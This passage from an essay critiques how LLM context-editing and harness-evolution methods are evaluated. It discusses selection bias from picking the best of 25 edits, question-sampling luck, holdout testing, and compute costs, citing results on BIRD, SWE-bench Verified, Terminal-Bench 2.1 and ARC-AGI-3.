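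Luck in sampling the answers is part of the problem. As in the earlier example of 21 equal contexts, if 25 edits were all as good as the seed, the best score among them could be expected to exceed their true level by up to 4.7 points. In principle, luck alone could therefore have produced most of the untrained editor's average gain over the seed, which was 5.0 points on BIRD and 3.6 on MMLU-Redux.

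The results varied by database. On Financial, the untrained editor gained nearly 13 points, too many to attribute to chance. On Toxicology it gained nothing, and on Formula 1 the best of GPT-5's 25 contexts scored slightly below the seed context. If those 25 had been as good as the seed, the best of them would almost certainly have scored above it. Some editors evidently made good contexts worse, and picking the best score only partly hid this.

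The choice of questions adds another kind of luck, which more answers per question can't reduce. If two contexts are equally good over a whole database but their success rates on any single question typically differ by 30 percentage points, their averages on 50 questions will typically differ by about 4 points. A search that compares dozens of contexts on the same 50 questions will therefore tend to pick one that suits those questions. The databases have between 106 and 191 problems, so the larger ones had enough problems for a separate final test.

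Every editor had 25 rounds and the same holdout problems, so much of this inflation cancels in comparisons between editors. The gap between the trained and untrained editors is therefore more trustworthy than the gap between either of them and the seed, which had only one chance to score well. The cancellation isn't perfect, because counting only the best edit raises the score more for an editor whose edits vary more in quality.

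A side experiment in Evo² has a small version of the same problem. With GPT-5-mini as an untrained editor, Xu and colleagues report 48.3% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, about twice the score of the best earlier system. But they took the better of the two top-ranked harnesses from their own method and tested only the top-ranked one from each of the others. This advantage can't explain a doubling, but it might explain a good part of the 2.8-point lead with Claude Haiku 4.5.

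Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, measured how misleading such selection can be. Their system edits the rules of a customer-service agent and also trains the agent itself. Success on tasks chosen because the agent had failed them rose from 46.4% to 50.8% when the researchers simply ran them again, while success on tasks it had always solved fell from 100% to 92.9%. Comparing the changed rules with the old rules' original results, instead of with a fresh run of the old rules, would have reversed 22 of the 60 decisions about whether to keep a set of changes.

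They guarded against this by choosing versions on 200 generated tasks, with eight attempts at each, and using the benchmark's official tasks only to report results. Over eight accepted updates, the gains on the two sets never differed by more than 2.1 points. They also considered only a few candidates for each update, which gives fewer chances to select a lucky score than 25 rounds do. LSE could take the same precaution with little extra compute by scoring each editor's final context once on problems not used in the search.

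Even with a good score on fresh problems, the number of attempts used in the search would still matter. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness editing with simpler ways to use the same number of attempts. The experiments used three commercial models, none of them trained as an editor, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. When the models could use the tasks' own tests as feedback, five rounds of editing raised the average success rate in one attempt from 67.6% to 69.7%.

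Five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any attempt passed the tests. That isn't quite comparable to the 69.7% figure, which counts a single attempt. But the harness-editing runs solved only 79.0% when any of five attempts could count, and models that revised their own answers solved 87.1%. Without test feedback, editing the harness slightly lowered the average. The edited harnesses also helped little on tasks outside the search.

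Long games were the exception. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover, adapting the harness to each game outperformed repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80%. The gain was 11% on another set of games. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that harness editing works there because the games are hard and unfamiliar and give a lot of feedback. BIRD partly resembles these games, since each database has its own conventions to discover and every question gives some evidence about them.

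LSE's trained and untrained editors both get 25 rounds in use, but the trained editor also needs computing for training. By the earlier estimates, building the pool and scoring the training edits took between 3.5 and 27 million answers, enough computing for roughly 340 to 2,700 complete runs of an untrained editor. A developer with five databases would do better to give the untrained editor more rounds, or several separate runs, and see how much of the 5-point gap that closes.
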